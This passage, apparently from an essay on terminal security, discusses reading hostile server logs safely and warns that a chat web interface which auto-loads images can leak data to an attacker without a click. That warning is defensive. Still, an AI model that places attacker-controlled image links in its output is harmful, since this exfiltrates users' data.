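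Qubes OS, which runs programs in separate virtual machines, makes this arrangement permanent. *Terminal Emulator Security* notes that Qubes doesn't help an administrator who needs privileged access to a server to read hostile logs, and concludes that there are no good options in that case. This is too pessimistic if the server hasn't been compromised, because the administrator can open the log in Vim or read it in a web-based log viewer. An attacker who controls the server can send any bytes over the SSH connection, whatever command the administrator types. Copying the log to a disposable machine and reading it there avoids displaying the server's output in the administrator's own terminal.

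A web page or graphical chat window ignores escape sequences, so it is a good place to read long answers from a model. However, a web interface that loads images automatically can send data to an attacker without the user clicking anything, so it needs its own precautions.
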